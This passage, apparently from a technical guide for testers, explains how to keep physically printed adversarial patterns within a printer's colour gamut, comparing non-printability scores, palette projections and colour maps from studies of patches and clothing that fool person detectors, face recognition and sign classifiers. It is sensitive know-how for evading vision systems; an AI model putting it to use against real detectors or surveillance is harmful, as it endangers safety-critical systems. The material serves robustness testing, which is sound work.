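A tester can keep the measurements as a list of points or use them to enclose a volume. A list contains only colours that the printer has produced, but colours in the gaps between points count as unprintable, even though the printer can make most of them. To enclose a volume, the tester joins the outermost points into a surface in CIELAB and accepts every colour inside it. The simplest surface is the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. Where the gamut dents inward, the hull includes some colours that the printer can't make. A list suits a pattern made of a few flat colours, while a volume is better for smooth gradations. Printer profiles can also contain gamut information, which *Evaluation and use of gamut information in ICC output profiles*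 (El Asaleh, Filicetti and Sharma, 2016) examines.

For many purposes even 216 colours are too many, and the tester reduces them to a palette. The common method is k-means clustering, which looks for $K$ colours $c_k$ that lie close to the measured colours $x_i$:

$$\min_{c_1,\ldots,c_K}\sum_i\min_k\lVert x_i-c_k\rVert^2$$

K-means clustering builds a palette by assigning each measured colour to the nearest palette colour, moving each palette colour to the average of its group, and repeating. Averages lie inside their groups, so the most saturated colours tend to disappear, and an average may be a colour that nobody has printed. Replacing each average with the nearest measured colour solves the second problem. Shrestha and colleagues chose chart colours this way for comparison palettes of 3 to 32 colours.

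Their main palette had eight colours with a mean chroma of 32.8, almost the same as the 32.7 measured over the full chart, so the reduction did not make the colours duller on average. However, k-means starts from random positions, and they had not fixed the random seed, so the eight colours differed slightly between runs. Anyone repeating such a test needs the list of colours as well as the method.

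Clustering in CIELAB separates colours that look different to people, so it is the natural choice if the pattern's appearance matters. If the effect on a model matters, RGB is a reasonable choice because it separates colours by pixel value, which is what the model receives, though neither space measures which colour differences a particular model is sensitive to.

*Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* uses ICC profiles instead of a printed chart. It clusters the colours of a garment photograph into six in sRGB, then uses the profiles to convert each one to ink amounts and back. The converted colours should be printable if the profiles describe the actual printer, dye and fabric. This saves work, but an inaccurate profile gives a wrong palette without warning, and printing a small chart is still the obvious way to check.

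A tester using a measured palette must also keep each requested colour alongside its recorded result. In the earlier example, the printable blue was requested as (46, 49, 146) and recorded as (58, 52, 128). The optimisation should use the recorded colour, but the file sent to the printer should contain the requested one. Putting (58, 52, 128) in the file would apply the printer and camera's colour shift a second time.

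### Earlier measured palettes

Shrestha and colleagues write that the original non-printability score relies on "a fixed reference palette rather than a measurement of the printer used". They know of no work before theirs that measured a specific printer's gamut and imposed it during optimisation, but they add that their literature survey is not exhaustive.

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) introduced the non-printability score in *Accessorize to a Crime*, which tested face recognition with printed, patterned eyeglass frames. To approximate their printer's gamut, they printed a palette covering a fifth of the RGB space at uniform spacing and photographed it. The photograph contained at least 10,000 distinct RGB triplets. Comparing every pixel of a pattern with all of them would have been slow, so the optimisation used only 30, chosen for minimal variance in distance from the full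 set.

They also mapped requested colours to printed ones, and chose values in the file that would print as close as possible to the intended pattern. This was worthwhile because printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, with a standard deviation of 38.22, whereas their subtlest digital attacks changed a pixel by only 1.7 on average.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DOEPatch*, used the same method for patches on cotton T-shirts. They printed the palette on their own DTF-400A printer, photographed it with a Redmi K50 Pro phone and reduced the result to 30 colours. *Adversarial T-shirt!*, which Shrestha and colleagues also list among the works with a fixed palette, used its 960 printed cells to fit a colour map. The claim about earlier work is therefore wrong for all three. The claim does hold for a tester who copies someone else's 30 colours without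 printing a chart, since those colours describe a different printer and material.

The distinct triplets counted in a photographed palette can include sensor noise and blends at the edges of cells, so 10,000 triplets may represent fewer than 10,000 separately printable colours. The 30 colours also depend on the lighting and the camera. Shrestha and colleagues improved on the older practice by reporting colour errors in ΔE00 and by comparing the measured palette with a uniform one under otherwise identical settings.

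Tan and colleagues checked their prints by comparing the distribution of hues in the digital patches with that in the photographed ones. The similarity was between 0.82 and 0.83 for the three patches, where 1 is a perfect match, and they concluded that the non-printability score had greatly reduced colour loss. A hue histogram cannot establish this because it ignores chroma and lightness, so a print could lose half its colourfulness and still match closely. They also printed no patch optimised without the non-printability score for comparison.

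### Errors that spoil a chart

Colours are converted twice if the design program converts the file for the printer and the driver then converts it again. The print may look plausible, only duller or with a slight cast. If the chart and the pattern both go through this double conversion, the chart still describes the pattern's colours correctly, although the available gamut may be smaller than necessary, but if only one of them does, the chart's measurements don't apply to the pattern. According to the manual for ChromIQ, a profiling program built on ArgyllCMS, Windows users have to switch off the driver's colour management by hand before printing a chart, so this mistake is easy to make.

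Automatic white balance is a particular risk because a chart and a pattern have different average colours. A uniform RGB grid averages to roughly grey, while a patch may be mostly red, so the camera may correct the two photographs differently. If it lowers the red channel's gain by 10%, a light grey of (200, 200, 200) becomes about (191, 200, 200). Locking the white balance keeps the correction the same in both photographs.

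Uneven light can cause larger errors. If a corner of the chart receives 20% less light than the centre, the same grey reads 200 at the centre and about 181 in the corner, which is about 7 units lower in CIELAB lightness. The tester can correct for this by photographing a blank sheet of the same material in the same position and dividing the chart's linear values by the sheet's.

A chart printed on photo paper does not show which colours the printer can reproduce on cotton, and even two papers sold under the same description can differ. Reprinting a dozen cells, including white, black and the most saturated colours, is usually enough to show whether a new material needs its own chart. Including these cells in the margin of every print will also reveal drift between runs. If the instrument's repeat readings vary by about 0.5 ΔE00, a difference of that size between prints is not evidence of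 drift.

Changing print shops can matter far more. Walker, Edlein and Barrett (2015), in *Buying From Web2Print Storefronts*, ordered the same postcards from ten online printers, without telling them about the study, and took about 7,200 readings. They sent each shop an RGB file and, at least a week apart, a CMYK file, which specifies amounts of ink. For the RGB file, the mean error over nine colours was 3.66 at a shop representing the best group, 9.45 at a middling one and 15.89 at one of the worst. These are plain CIELAB distances, so they are not comparable with the ΔE00 figures above. Greys came out best and saturated colours worst:

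| Colour | RGB file, best to worst shop | CMYK file, best to worst shop |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow-orange | 4.56 to 26.68 | 4.18 to 22.56 |
| Red | 5.12 to 24.21 | 2.10 to 24.62 |
| Green | 2.78 to 23.13 | 3.57 to 15.02 |

The best shops closely matched all three colours, so the other shops' large errors probably came more from how they handled the files than from the limits of printing. The RGB version used Adobe RGB, a larger colour space than sRGB, but had no embedded profile, and a shop that read it as sRGB would have printed duller colours. With the CMYK version, which had an embedded profile, the mean error fell from 15.89 to 11.74 at the shop from the worst group but rose slightly, from 3.66 to 3.90, at the shop from the best group.

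Walker and colleagues found no consistent relation between accuracy and price, which ranged from $37.44 to $163.97 for fifty cards. The study doesn't isolate how one shop's output drifts over time, because the orders placed a week apart used different files. A tester who uses an outside print shop can avoid most of the uncertainty by printing the chart on the same sheet as the pattern.

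## Keeping a pattern within printable colours: penalties, palettes and projections

A measured palette affects the pattern only if the optimisation uses it. The usual method adds a penalty for unprintable colours to the loss, the number that the optimisation reduces. This penalty discourages unprintable colours but does not rule them out. Stricter methods confine every pixel to the palette or to the gamut.

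### Two formulas for the non-printability score

Sharif and colleagues defined the non-printability score (NPS) of a pixel $\hat p$ as the product of its distances to all the colours $p$ in a palette $P$, with each channel on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{NPS}(\hat p)=\prod_{p\in P}|\hat p-p|$$

A product is zero as soon as one factor is zero, so a pixel that matches any palette colour costs nothing. The score of the whole pattern is the sum over its pixels. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in the supplement to *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, use the same product but add it up over the set $R(\delta)$ of distinct colours in the pattern $\delta$:

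$$\mathrm{NPS}(\delta)=\sum_{\hat p\in R(\delta)}\;\prod_{p\in P}|\hat p-p|$$

In this version a colour counts once, whether it fills half the sticker or a single pixel.

A different formula has since become common. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, optimised a patch about 40 cm square to hide people from the object detector YOLOv2. They credit their score to Sharif and colleagues, but it replaces the product with the distance to the nearest palette colour:

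$$L_{nps}=\sum_{\hat p}\min_{c\in C}|\hat p-c|$$

Here $C$ is the palette, and the sum runs over all the pixels of the patch.

Suppose a palette has three colours: a duller red (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), a dull blue (0.2, 0.2, 0.8) and a light grey (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). A pure red pixel, (1, 0, 0), is 0.35 from the duller red, 1.15 from the blue and 1.28 from the grey. The product of these distances is 0.51 and their minimum is 0.35, so with three colours the two formulas give fairly similar scores.

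Now suppose the tester measures 27 more colours, each at a distance of 0.5 from pure red, which brings the palette to thirty, as many as Sharif and colleagues used. The closest printable colour is still the duller red, so the nearest-colour score stays at 0.35. The product falls to $0.51\times0.5^{27}$, or about 4 billionths, although pure red is no easier to print than before.

The gradient shrinks along with the product. If $d_k$ is the distance to palette colour $k$, and $u_k$ is a vector of length 1 pointing from that colour to the pixel, then

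$$\nabla\prod_k d_k=\Big(\prod_k d_k\Big)\sum_k\frac{u_k}{d_k}$$

The penalty's gradient at pure red has a length of about 2.2 with a three-colour palette but at most 0.0000002 with thirty colours, so with thirty the penalty hardly moves the pixel unless its weight is very large. Optimisers that rescale their steps, such as Adam, don't solve this problem, because they rescale the attack's gradient and the penalty's gradient together. The gradient of the distance to the nearest colour has length 1 whatever the size of the palette.

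The product does not become negligible for every pixel. Thirty distances of 0.9 multiply to 0.04, while thirty of 0.5 multiply to about a billionth. The penalty therefore acts mainly on colours far from the palette as a whole, and hardly affects colours just outside the gamut. It also may not push a pixel towards the nearest printable colour, because each palette colour pulls in proportion to $1/d_k$. The duller red pulls with a strength of 2.9, while the 27 added colours could together reach 54 if they all lay in the same direction.

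### Why scores from different papers rarely compare

Both formulas are still used under the same name. *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (Bai, Luo and Zhao, 2021) and *Ti-Patch* (2024) use the product, summed over all pixels. Tan and colleagues use the distance to the nearest colour, as does the survey by Guesmi and colleagues. Wei and colleagues square that distance in their survey. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020) adds up the differences in the three channels instead of taking the straight-line distance.

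For the pure red pixel and the three-colour palette, these choices give very different numbers, as does the choice of channel scale:

| Formula | Channels from 0 to 1 | Channels from 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of all distances | 0.51 | 8.4 million |
| Nearest distance | 0.35 | 88 |
| Nearest distance, squared | 0.12 | 7,803 |
| Nearest sum of channel differences | 0.60 | 153 |

With thirty palette colours, changing the channel scale multiplies the product by $255^{30}$, a number with 73 digits. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) divides the score by the number of pixels, but most of the other papers do not. For a patch of 300 × 300 pixels, this means dividing the score by 90,000.

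A published score is therefore of little use to other testers without the exact formula, the palette and the channel scale. Shrestha and colleagues keep a conventional NPS term, computed in RGB, so that readers can compare their value with other studies, but this works only for studies with the same formula and a similar palette. They also report the median ΔE00 from the pattern's colours to the nearest reproducible colour, which is easier to interpret because it has a fixed unit and does not grow with the size of the patch.

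### Choosing the weight

Thys and colleagues minimise

$$L=\alpha L_{nps}+\beta L_{tv}+L_{obj}$$

where $L_{obj}$ is the detector's highest score for the presence of an object, and $L_{tv}$, the total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much attack strength the optimisation will give up for printable colours and smoothness. Thys and colleagues report only that they determined the weights empirically. Their paper gives no values, so anyone repeating the test has to look for them in the released code.

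The paper also does not test whether the penalty helped. In digital images, the best patch reduced the share of people detected to 26%, compared with 87% for a patch of random noise. For the printed patch, Thys and colleagues show video footage and judge that it works quite well, but they give no success rate and no comparison with a patch optimised without the penalty. Bai and colleagues added their penalty only for the printed test, in which a classifier's accuracy on road signs fell from 89.3% to 45.3%, and they also had no print made without the penalty for comparison.

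Some other papers do give weights. Sharif and colleagues used 0.25 for the product form and 0.15 for smoothness, and explain that each attack took too much computation to allow a broad search. Tan and colleagues considered values from 0 to 0.05 for the nearest-colour form and chose 0.01, with 0.165 for smoothness. Copying either paper's weights without the code behind them would be a mistake. Tan and colleagues' patch has 90,000 pixels, so an average distance of 0.1 would give a sum of 9,000 and a weighted penalty of 90, whereas a detector's confidence in a single box cannot exceed 1. Their code may well average over the pixels, even though the printed formula is a sum.

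They adjusted the weight by looking at the results, and concluded that it should be lowered because brighter patches differed more from their prints. This is surprising, since a lower weight lets colours move further from the palette. The palette itself may have contained colours that printed badly in the final pattern, but they do not explain their conclusion.

It is more reliable to run the optimisation at several weights, each a few times larger than the last, and record the attack success rate and the share of pixels that lie further from the gamut than a chosen tolerance. The smallest weight that makes this share acceptable is a reasonable choice. Recolouring the digital pattern with the measured colours then gives a first check without printing it.

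Giving the non-printability penalty too large a weight can leave the optimisation with too few useful colours. *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) gives this as the reason its printed patches never raised a detector's confidence in a false stop sign above 0.5. Blur or glare could produce the same result, so testing the explanation would require a matched print made without the penalty.

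### What the penalty leaves undone

A pixel stays unprintable whenever the attack gains more from its colour than the penalty takes away. Suppose that moving a pixel towards the palette makes the attack worse by 0.2 per unit of distance, and that the penalty has a weight of 0.5. The plain nearest-colour distance pulls with a constant strength of 0.5, so the pixel moves all the way to the palette. If the attack worsened by 0.6 per unit, the pixel would not move towards the palette at all. With the squared distance, the pull is $2\times0.5\times d$, which weakens as the pixel gets closer. If the attack worsens by 0.2 per unit, the pixel stops at a distance of 0.2, or 51 units on the 0–255 scale. A low average score can also hide a few pixels with very poor colours, which may be the ones the attack depends on most.

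The penalty also treats printable colours as unprintable if they lie between palette colours. For example, the pink (0.85, 0.55, 0.55) is halfway between the duller red and the light grey. A printer that can make both can almost certainly make the pink by using less ink. Yet the pink is 0.50 from the nearest palette colour, while pure red, which this printer cannot make, is 0.35 away, so the nearest-colour score penalises the printable colour more heavily. The product form ranks them correctly here, with 0.19 for the pink and 0.51 for the red, though it has the other faults described above. A longer palette reduces the problem for the nearest-colour form because it leaves smaller gaps.

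A score of zero means only that every pixel equals some colour on the list, so the print may still differ from the file. If the list contains recorded colours, the tester still has to replace them with the requested ones before printing.

### A soft minimum and a tolerance in ΔE00

Shrestha and colleagues measure distances in ΔE00 instead of RGB and divide the job between two penalties. They call the palette colours inks, although most of them are mixtures of several physical inks. An ordinary minimum produces a gradient towards the nearest ink only, so they replace it with a soft minimum:

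$$L_{ink}=\frac{1}{\Delta_{ref}}\,\mathbb{E}_u\Big[-\beta\log\sum_k e^{-\Delta E_{00}(\delta(u),\,c_k)/\beta}\Big]$$

Here $\delta(u)$ is the pattern's colour at position $u$, $c_k$ is an ink, and $\mathbb{E}_u$ is the average over the pattern. The constant $\Delta_{ref}$ sets the unit, and $\beta$, set to 0.25, determines how soft the minimum is.

Suppose a pixel's three closest inks are at distances of 3.0, 3.2 and 8.0. The exponentials give the closest ink 69% of the pull on the pixel, the second 31%, and the third almost none. The soft minimum is 2.91, just below the true minimum of 3.0. If the second ink were at 4.0 instead of 3.2, its share would fall to about 2%.

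The arithmetic shows that this setting of $\beta$ gives gradient to the two nearest inks only when they are almost equally close, although Shrestha and colleagues describe it as giving gradient to both. With a palette of eight well-separated colours, most pixels will be pulled towards a single ink, much as with an ordinary minimum. The soft version mainly smooths the switch from one ink to another. A larger $\beta$ would spread the pull over more inks, but it could also draw pixels towards a mixture that matches none of them.

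The companion penalty leaves small deviations alone:

$$L_{gamut}=\frac{1}{\Delta_{ref}}\,\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\min_k\Delta E_{00}(\delta(u),c_k)-\Delta_{ref}\big)\Big]$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, if the tolerance $\Delta_{ref}$ is 3, a colour 2 away from the nearest ink gets no penalty, and a colour 9 away gets a penalty of $(9-3)/3=2$.

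A tolerance can solve the problem of the pink pixel if the list is dense enough that every printable colour lies within the tolerance of a measured one. With eight inks the gaps are far too wide for that, so a tester who wants smooth gradations would do better to apply the tolerance to the full list of measured chart colours than to a reduced palette.

Shrestha and colleagues weight the tolerance penalty at 0.05 and the conventional NPS at 0.02. These weights matter less than in an ordinary patch optimisation because a separate projection already forces the pattern onto the palette.

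### Snapping every pixel to the palette

A projection replaces a forbidden value with a permitted one. If the tester has stored the gamut as a volume, the projection moves each colour outside it to the nearest point on its surface and leaves those inside unchanged. For a palette, the projection replaces each pixel's colour with the nearest one in the palette.

Doing this once, after the optimisation has finished, is risky because the attack may depend on differences that the replacement removes. The projection therefore belongs inside the optimisation, but there the gradient causes a problem. A small change in a pixel usually leaves its nearest palette colour the same, so the true gradient of the snapping step is zero almost everywhere. The common solution is a surrogate gradient, a substitute used only for calculating the update:

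1. Keep a hidden version of the pattern whose pixels can take any value.
2. Snap each hidden pixel to the nearest palette colour and run the model on the result.
3. Calculate how the loss would change if the snapped colours changed slightly.
4. Apply that gradient to the hidden pixels as if the snapping had not happened, and repeat.

Treating the snap as if it changed nothing gives it an identity gradient. In the three-colour example, the hidden pixel starts at (1, 0, 0), and the model receives the duller red. Suppose each gradient step lowers red and raises blue by 0.02. The model's input does not change for 25 steps. At the 26th, the hidden blue value exceeds the red one, and the colour the model receives jumps from (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.8).

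That jump is a weakness because the gradient gives the effect of a slightly bluer red, which is not on the palette, while the pixel can only change to a completely different colour. If the jump makes the attack worse, the pixel may keep moving back and forth across the boundary.

Shrestha and colleagues compared this snapping method with one that gives each region of the decal an adjustable score for every ink and uses the ink with the highest score. They fitted both versions to four fixed images, without EOT. The loss stopped improving at 0.68 within 100 steps with snapping, but fell to 0.43 with ink scores. Switching from snapping to ink scores also raised the share of vehicle pixels that the attack removed outside the decal from 19.5% to 28.2%.

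On held-out images, however, the two methods had almost identical attack success rates, 0.136 and 0.139, from one run each. The better search for colours helped when the decal had to work in four images, but made no clear difference across many vehicles and views.

Another of their experiments shows why the optimisation method matters when judging robustness. A decal optimised with snapping against the segmentation model UPerNet-Swin-T succeeded in only 0.5% of cases, about the same as an unoptimised decal. The rate rose to 5.9% when they switched to ink scores and also changed the attack loss, so the gain may not come from the colour method. But the earlier result would have made the model look immune when the optimisation had failed.

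A hard palette also keeps a pattern printable only if every colour on its list is printable. Shrestha and colleagues added the flat colours of a reference design to their measured inks, because the decal had to resemble that design. They conclude from the median distance of 0.0 that every colour in the finished decal is printable. A median of zero shows this for only half of the colours, so a tester should check the largest distance too.

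### Letting the optimisation choose among fixed colours

Each pixel can have a score for every colour in a fixed palette, so no hidden RGB value is needed. The optimisation adjusts these scores, which set the probability that the pixel takes each colour. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) used this approach for camouflage patterns on T-shirts and trousers.

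The simplest way to turn probabilities into a colour is to mix the palette's colours in those proportions. Suppose a pixel has probabilities of 0.6 for the duller red, 0.3 for the blue and 0.1 for the light grey. The mixture is (0.63, 0.27, 0.45), a purplish red that is not on the palette. Drawing one colour at random would keep the pixel on the palette, but a random draw has no useful gradient.

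Hu and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax method, which approximates a random draw with a formula that does have a gradient. It adds a random number $g_i$, drawn from a particular distribution called the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each probability $p_i$. Picking the colour with the largest sum is exactly equivalent to drawing colours with the original probabilities. To obtain a gradient, the method replaces the strict choice of the largest with a weighted mixture of the colours $c_i$:

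$$c=\sum_i c_i\,\frac{e^{(g_i+\log p_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(g_j+\log p_j)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the mixture comes to a single colour. If the random numbers for the pixel above are 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3, the blue has the largest sum. At a temperature of 1, the result is still a mixture, (0.43, 0.22, 0.60). At 0.1 it is (0.20, 0.20, 0.80), which is the palette's blue to two decimal places.

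A low temperature gives cleaner colours, but the gradient then becomes very small for most pixels and very large for the few near a tie. A common compromise is to start with a high temperature and lower it. Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, do this while choosing among small tiles to assemble a camouflage pattern. They also use a straight-through version of the method:

$$\hat H=\mathrm{sg}(H-P)+P$$

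Here $P$ holds the soft weights, and $H$ has a 1 for the chosen tile and 0 for the others. The operation sg leaves a value unchanged but makes the gradient calculation treat it as a constant. The two copies of $P$ cancel, so the model receives the hard choice $H$, never a mixture of tiles, while the gradient comes from $P$. The tiles contain a fixed set of colours, but an adjustable setting controls how sharp the boundaries between coloured areas are, so blended colours may still appear inside a tile.

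Hu and colleagues scatter control points over the fabric, each assigned to one colour. The closer a pixel is to a colour's points, the more likely it is to take that colour. The optimisation moves the points, which produces connected patches instead of independently coloured pixels. It can also adjust part of the random numbers used to draw colours from these probabilities. Giving it more control over these numbers raised the attack success rate but made the pattern look less like camouflage.

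In the physical test, the garment made with Hu and colleagues' full method evaded the detector Faster R-CNN in 85.94% of cases, against 0.00% for random camouflage. A third garment, optimised without simulated warping of the cloth, reached only 19.27%, although its colours came from the same kind of fixed set. Discrete colours alone are therefore not enough to make a pattern work in print. They also do not remove the repeatable colour shift, and Hu and colleagues calibrated the colours for fabric as well.

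*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) goes further and fixes the colour of every point, so only the positions can change. Each pixel takes its colour from the nearest of 256 points. A 256 × 256-pixel pattern then has 512 adjustable numbers instead of 196,608, and the optimisation needs no colour penalty. To obtain a gradient, the method blends colours slightly where two points are almost equally near, which leaves some borders visibly soft. If two points nearly coincide, the blend can extend over the whole area they share.

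In that study's simulations, repainting the optimised patterns in a different palette largely removed their effect on person detectors. The shapes were not effective on their own, so a tester should settle on the palette before optimising them. The result doesn't show how accurate the printed colours need to be, because switching from one camouflage palette to another changes the colours much more than printing typically does.

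### Which method suits which pattern

| Method | Are all colours printable? | Most suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Product NPS | No guarantee | Reproducing an earlier study |
| Nearest-colour NPS | No guarantee | A quick addition to existing patch code |
| ΔE00 penalty with a tolerance | Mostly, if the weight is high enough | Smooth gradations, with a dense list of measured colours |
| Projection onto a gamut volume | Yes, if the volume is accurate | Smooth gradations that must stay inside the gamut |
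| Snapping with a surrogate gradient | Yes, if every listed colour is | Flat colours, with code that already optimises pixels |
| Gumbel-softmax | Yes, after a final hard choice | Flat colours, when snapping stalls |
| Fixed colours with movable shapes | Yes, apart from blended borders | Camouflage-like patterns with a settled palette |

The nearest-colour penalty is probably enough for a first test with an ordinary inkjet printer, provided that the tester checks the finished pattern against the measured gamut. A hard palette is worth the extra work if finished patterns keep containing unprintable pixels, or if the production process allows only a few colours.

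Before printing a pattern made by a method that blends colours during optimisation, the tester needs to replace each blended pixel with its most probable or nearest palette colour and run the model again. If the attack success rate drops sharply, the pattern relied on colours outside the palette, and the tester can lower the temperature or switch to the straight-through version.

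## Predicting the camera's colours from the file's colours

Even a printable colour changes when it is printed and photographed. For a pattern made of eight flat colours, the tester only needs a list of the eight colours the camera recorded. A pattern with smooth gradations may contain thousands of colours that were never on the test chart, so the tester needs a colour map that also covers the colours between those on the chart.

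Fitting one is ordinary regression. Each chart cell supplies a pair: its requested colour $x_i$ and its average recorded colour $y_i$. The tester picks a type of function $m$ with adjustable numbers $\theta$ and finds the values that make the squared prediction errors smallest:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\lVert m_\theta(x_i)-y_i\rVert^2$$

The tester can then apply the map during optimisation, so that the model receives the predicted camera colours, or invert it to correct a finished file before printing.

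### Using the map forwards or backwards

Suppose that for one channel, with values from 0 to 1, the fit gives

$$\text{recorded}=0.12+0.68\times\text{requested}$$

Black ink then gives a recorded value of 0.12, because even the darkest print reflects some light, and white paper gives 0.80.

To use the map forwards, the tester puts it between the pattern and the model. At each step, the optimisation converts the requested values into predicted recorded values, pastes the converted pattern into the scene and runs the model on the result. By the chain rule, passing the gradient back through the map multiplies it by 0.68 here. Because the optimisation adjusts the requested values, the finished file can be printed without further conversion.

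To use the map backwards, the tester optimises the pattern without it, treats the result as the colours the camera should record, and calculates each file value as (target − 0.12) / 0.68. A target of 0.50 requires a file value of 0.56. A target of 0.95 would require 1.22, but the maximum is 1, which the camera records as 0.80. A target of 0.05 would require −0.10, but the minimum is 0, which the camera records as 0.12. A pattern that alternates between 0.05 and 0.95 therefore loses about a quarter of its contrast, which falls from 0.90 to 0.68, and no correction of the file can restore it.

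The forward use is therefore usually better. With the map included, the optimisation never relies on a contrast above 0.68 and can search for a pattern that works without it. Correcting the file afterwards makes sense when the pattern is already fixed, for example when a tester reprints a published patch on a different printer.

Using the map during the optimisation and then inverting it is a mistake, because it corrects the colours twice. Suppose the optimisation produces a file value of 0.56, which the camera will record as 0.50. Inverting the map would raise the file value to 0.65, and the camera would record 0.56 instead of 0.50.

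Sharif and colleagues' correction for their eyeglass frames used the map backwards. With three channels, each recorded value depends on all three requested ones, so there is usually no simple formula to solve. The request $\tilde p$ for an intended colour $p$ is instead the one with the smallest predicted error:

$$\tilde p=\arg\min_{q}\,|p-m(q)|$$

A search limited to values that a file can contain always returns a usable requested colour, and the remaining distance from the target colour shows how far off the print will be. Fitting a second regression, from recorded colours to requested ones, is quicker but can return values that no file can contain, such as 1.22. Sharif and colleagues used the correction for their printed frames but did not test matching uncorrected frames, so their results do not show how much it helped.

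### Choosing the type of function

The simplest maps treat red, green and blue separately. *REAP* (2022), a benchmark for adversarial patches on traffic signs, tries polynomials of degree 0 to 3 in the pixel value. It uses the sign in place of a printed chart, fitting the polynomials to pairs of pixels from a real photograph of the sign and a digital image of the same sign, then applies the fitted function to the patch.

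Separate curves for each channel can describe a change in brightness or contrast, but not an ink that affects two channels. Lowering the requested green adds magenta ink, which also absorbs some blue light, so the recorded blue falls too. A separate curve for blue predicts no change. A tester can check for this effect by comparing chart cells with the same requested blue but different requested greens.

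A polynomial in all three channels can include such effects. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* used a quadratic one. With requested values $r$, $g$ and $b$, a full quadratic has ten terms, and the prediction for the red channel is

$$\hat R=a_0+a_1r+a_2g+a_3b+a_4r^2+a_5g^2+a_6b^2+a_7rg+a_8rb+a_9gb$$

The last three terms let the effect of one channel depend on the level of another. Green and blue use the same terms with their own coefficients, which makes 30 adjustable numbers in total.

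The T-shirt chart's 960 cells give 960 equations for the ten coefficients of each channel, so random errors in single cells largely cancel out. If those errors have a standard deviation of $s$, they typically shift the fitted values by $s\sqrt{10/960}$, about a tenth of $s$.

A low-order polynomial fits poorly at the edge of the gamut, where the printed colour stops changing even if the requested colour keeps changing. Suppose a channel prints correctly up to 0.6 and then stays at 0.6 for any higher request. A quadratic fitted to six evenly spaced requests from 0 to 1 predicts −0.02 for a request of 0, and 0.55 for a request of 0.6. The prediction peaks at 0.62 near a request of 0.89 and then falls, so optimising for a brighter pixel would lower a request of 1.

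A third-order polynomial can follow such a bend more closely. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fits one to a printed chart photographed by a robot's own camera. With all its cross terms, the polynomial has 20 coefficients per channel, which also makes its predictions more likely to fluctuate in parts of the colour range where the chart has few cells.

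A lookup table stores the recorded colour for every cell of a chart laid out as a grid and interpolates between neighbours. If requests of 0.4 and 0.6 gave recorded values of 0.40 and 0.52, the table predicts 0.43 for a request of 0.45. In three dimensions, it mixes the recorded colours of the eight chart cells that surround the request. The prediction always lies between measured values, so it can't overshoot. But the table copies each cell's measurement error, which a polynomial would average out, and its slope changes abruptly from one grid box to the next.

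Small neural networks lie between these two. *TRAP* uses one with two layers of 16 units to predict the three recorded values from the three requested values, which takes 387 parameters. PadvFace, the face-sticker method in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, uses a two-layer network with 100 hidden nodes. If that means one hidden layer and one output layer, it has 703 parameters, fitted to 1,536 recorded values from 512 colours. A network can represent the flat edge of a gamut, but its predictions for colours between those on the chart aren't guaranteed to be sensible, and two training runs can give slightly different maps.

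The chart sizes below are rules of thumb, apart from the lookup table's.

| Map | Adjustable numbers | Chart colours | Behaviour between chart colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line per channel | 6 | About 20 | Smooth, but ignores effects across channels |
| Quadratic polynomial | 30 | About 100 | Smooth, but inaccurate at the gamut's edge |
| Third-order polynomial | 60 | About 200 | Better at the edge, but may swing where cells are sparse |
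| Lookup table, 6 × 6 × 6 | 648 | 216, on a full grid | Never overshoots, but copies measurement errors |
| Network in *TRAP* | 387 | Several hundred | Flexible, usually smooth |
| Network in PadvFace | 703 | 500 or more | More flexible, with more risk of fitting noise |

A polynomial is a sensible first choice for most printed patterns because ordinary least squares fits it in one step and a few hundred colour cells are enough. If its errors are concentrated among saturated colours, a lookup table or a small network is worth trying. With any accurate map, the gradient almost vanishes where many file colours print alike, so a pixel that starts at an extreme colour may stay there. Starting the pattern from mid-grey reduces this risk.

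Some maps need more than the requested colour as input. *SLAP* (2020) projects light onto an object instead of printing a pattern, so the recorded colour also depends on the surface. It averages the recorded colour for each combination of surface colour and projected colour, and fits a network with two hidden layers to these triples. A tester who prints on fabrics of several colours could include the fabric's colour in the same way. *PatchBackdoor* (2023) fits a lightweight convolutional network to a printed calibration board. Such a network can also take neighbouring pixels into account, unlike the maps in the table.

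The tester must also choose a colour space for the fit. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020), another projector study, found that regression in CIELAB reproduced colours more accurately than regression in RGB. This result may not hold for printing. A fit in CIELAB also gives most weight to the errors that people notice most, whereas the vision model receives RGB values, so it is safer to fit the map in both spaces and compare the errors in RGB.

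### What the colour map contributed to the T-shirt

In *Adversarial T-shirt!*, the optimisation adds slight random noise to the pattern, warps it like cloth, applies the colour map, and then randomly changes the brightness, contrast and blur. This order makes sense because the map predicts the colours in one chart photograph, and the later random changes cover variation around that prediction.

The map replaced the non-printability score, whose weight is hard to choose and which makes the optimisation difficult because it isn't smooth. A forward map can replace the score because it converts an unprintable colour into the one the printer would produce. The pattern may still contain unprintable colours, but the attack can't depend on them. This holds only if the map is accurate at the edge of the gamut, where a quadratic fits worst.

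The paper does not report the map's prediction error or a test without the map. It does compare its patterns with one made using the code of Thys and colleagues, whose method includes a non-printability penalty. All the patterns targeted older models for detecting people. The last column below is the printed success rate divided by the digital one.

| Detector | Pattern | Digital success | Printed success | Share kept |
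|---|---|---|---|---|
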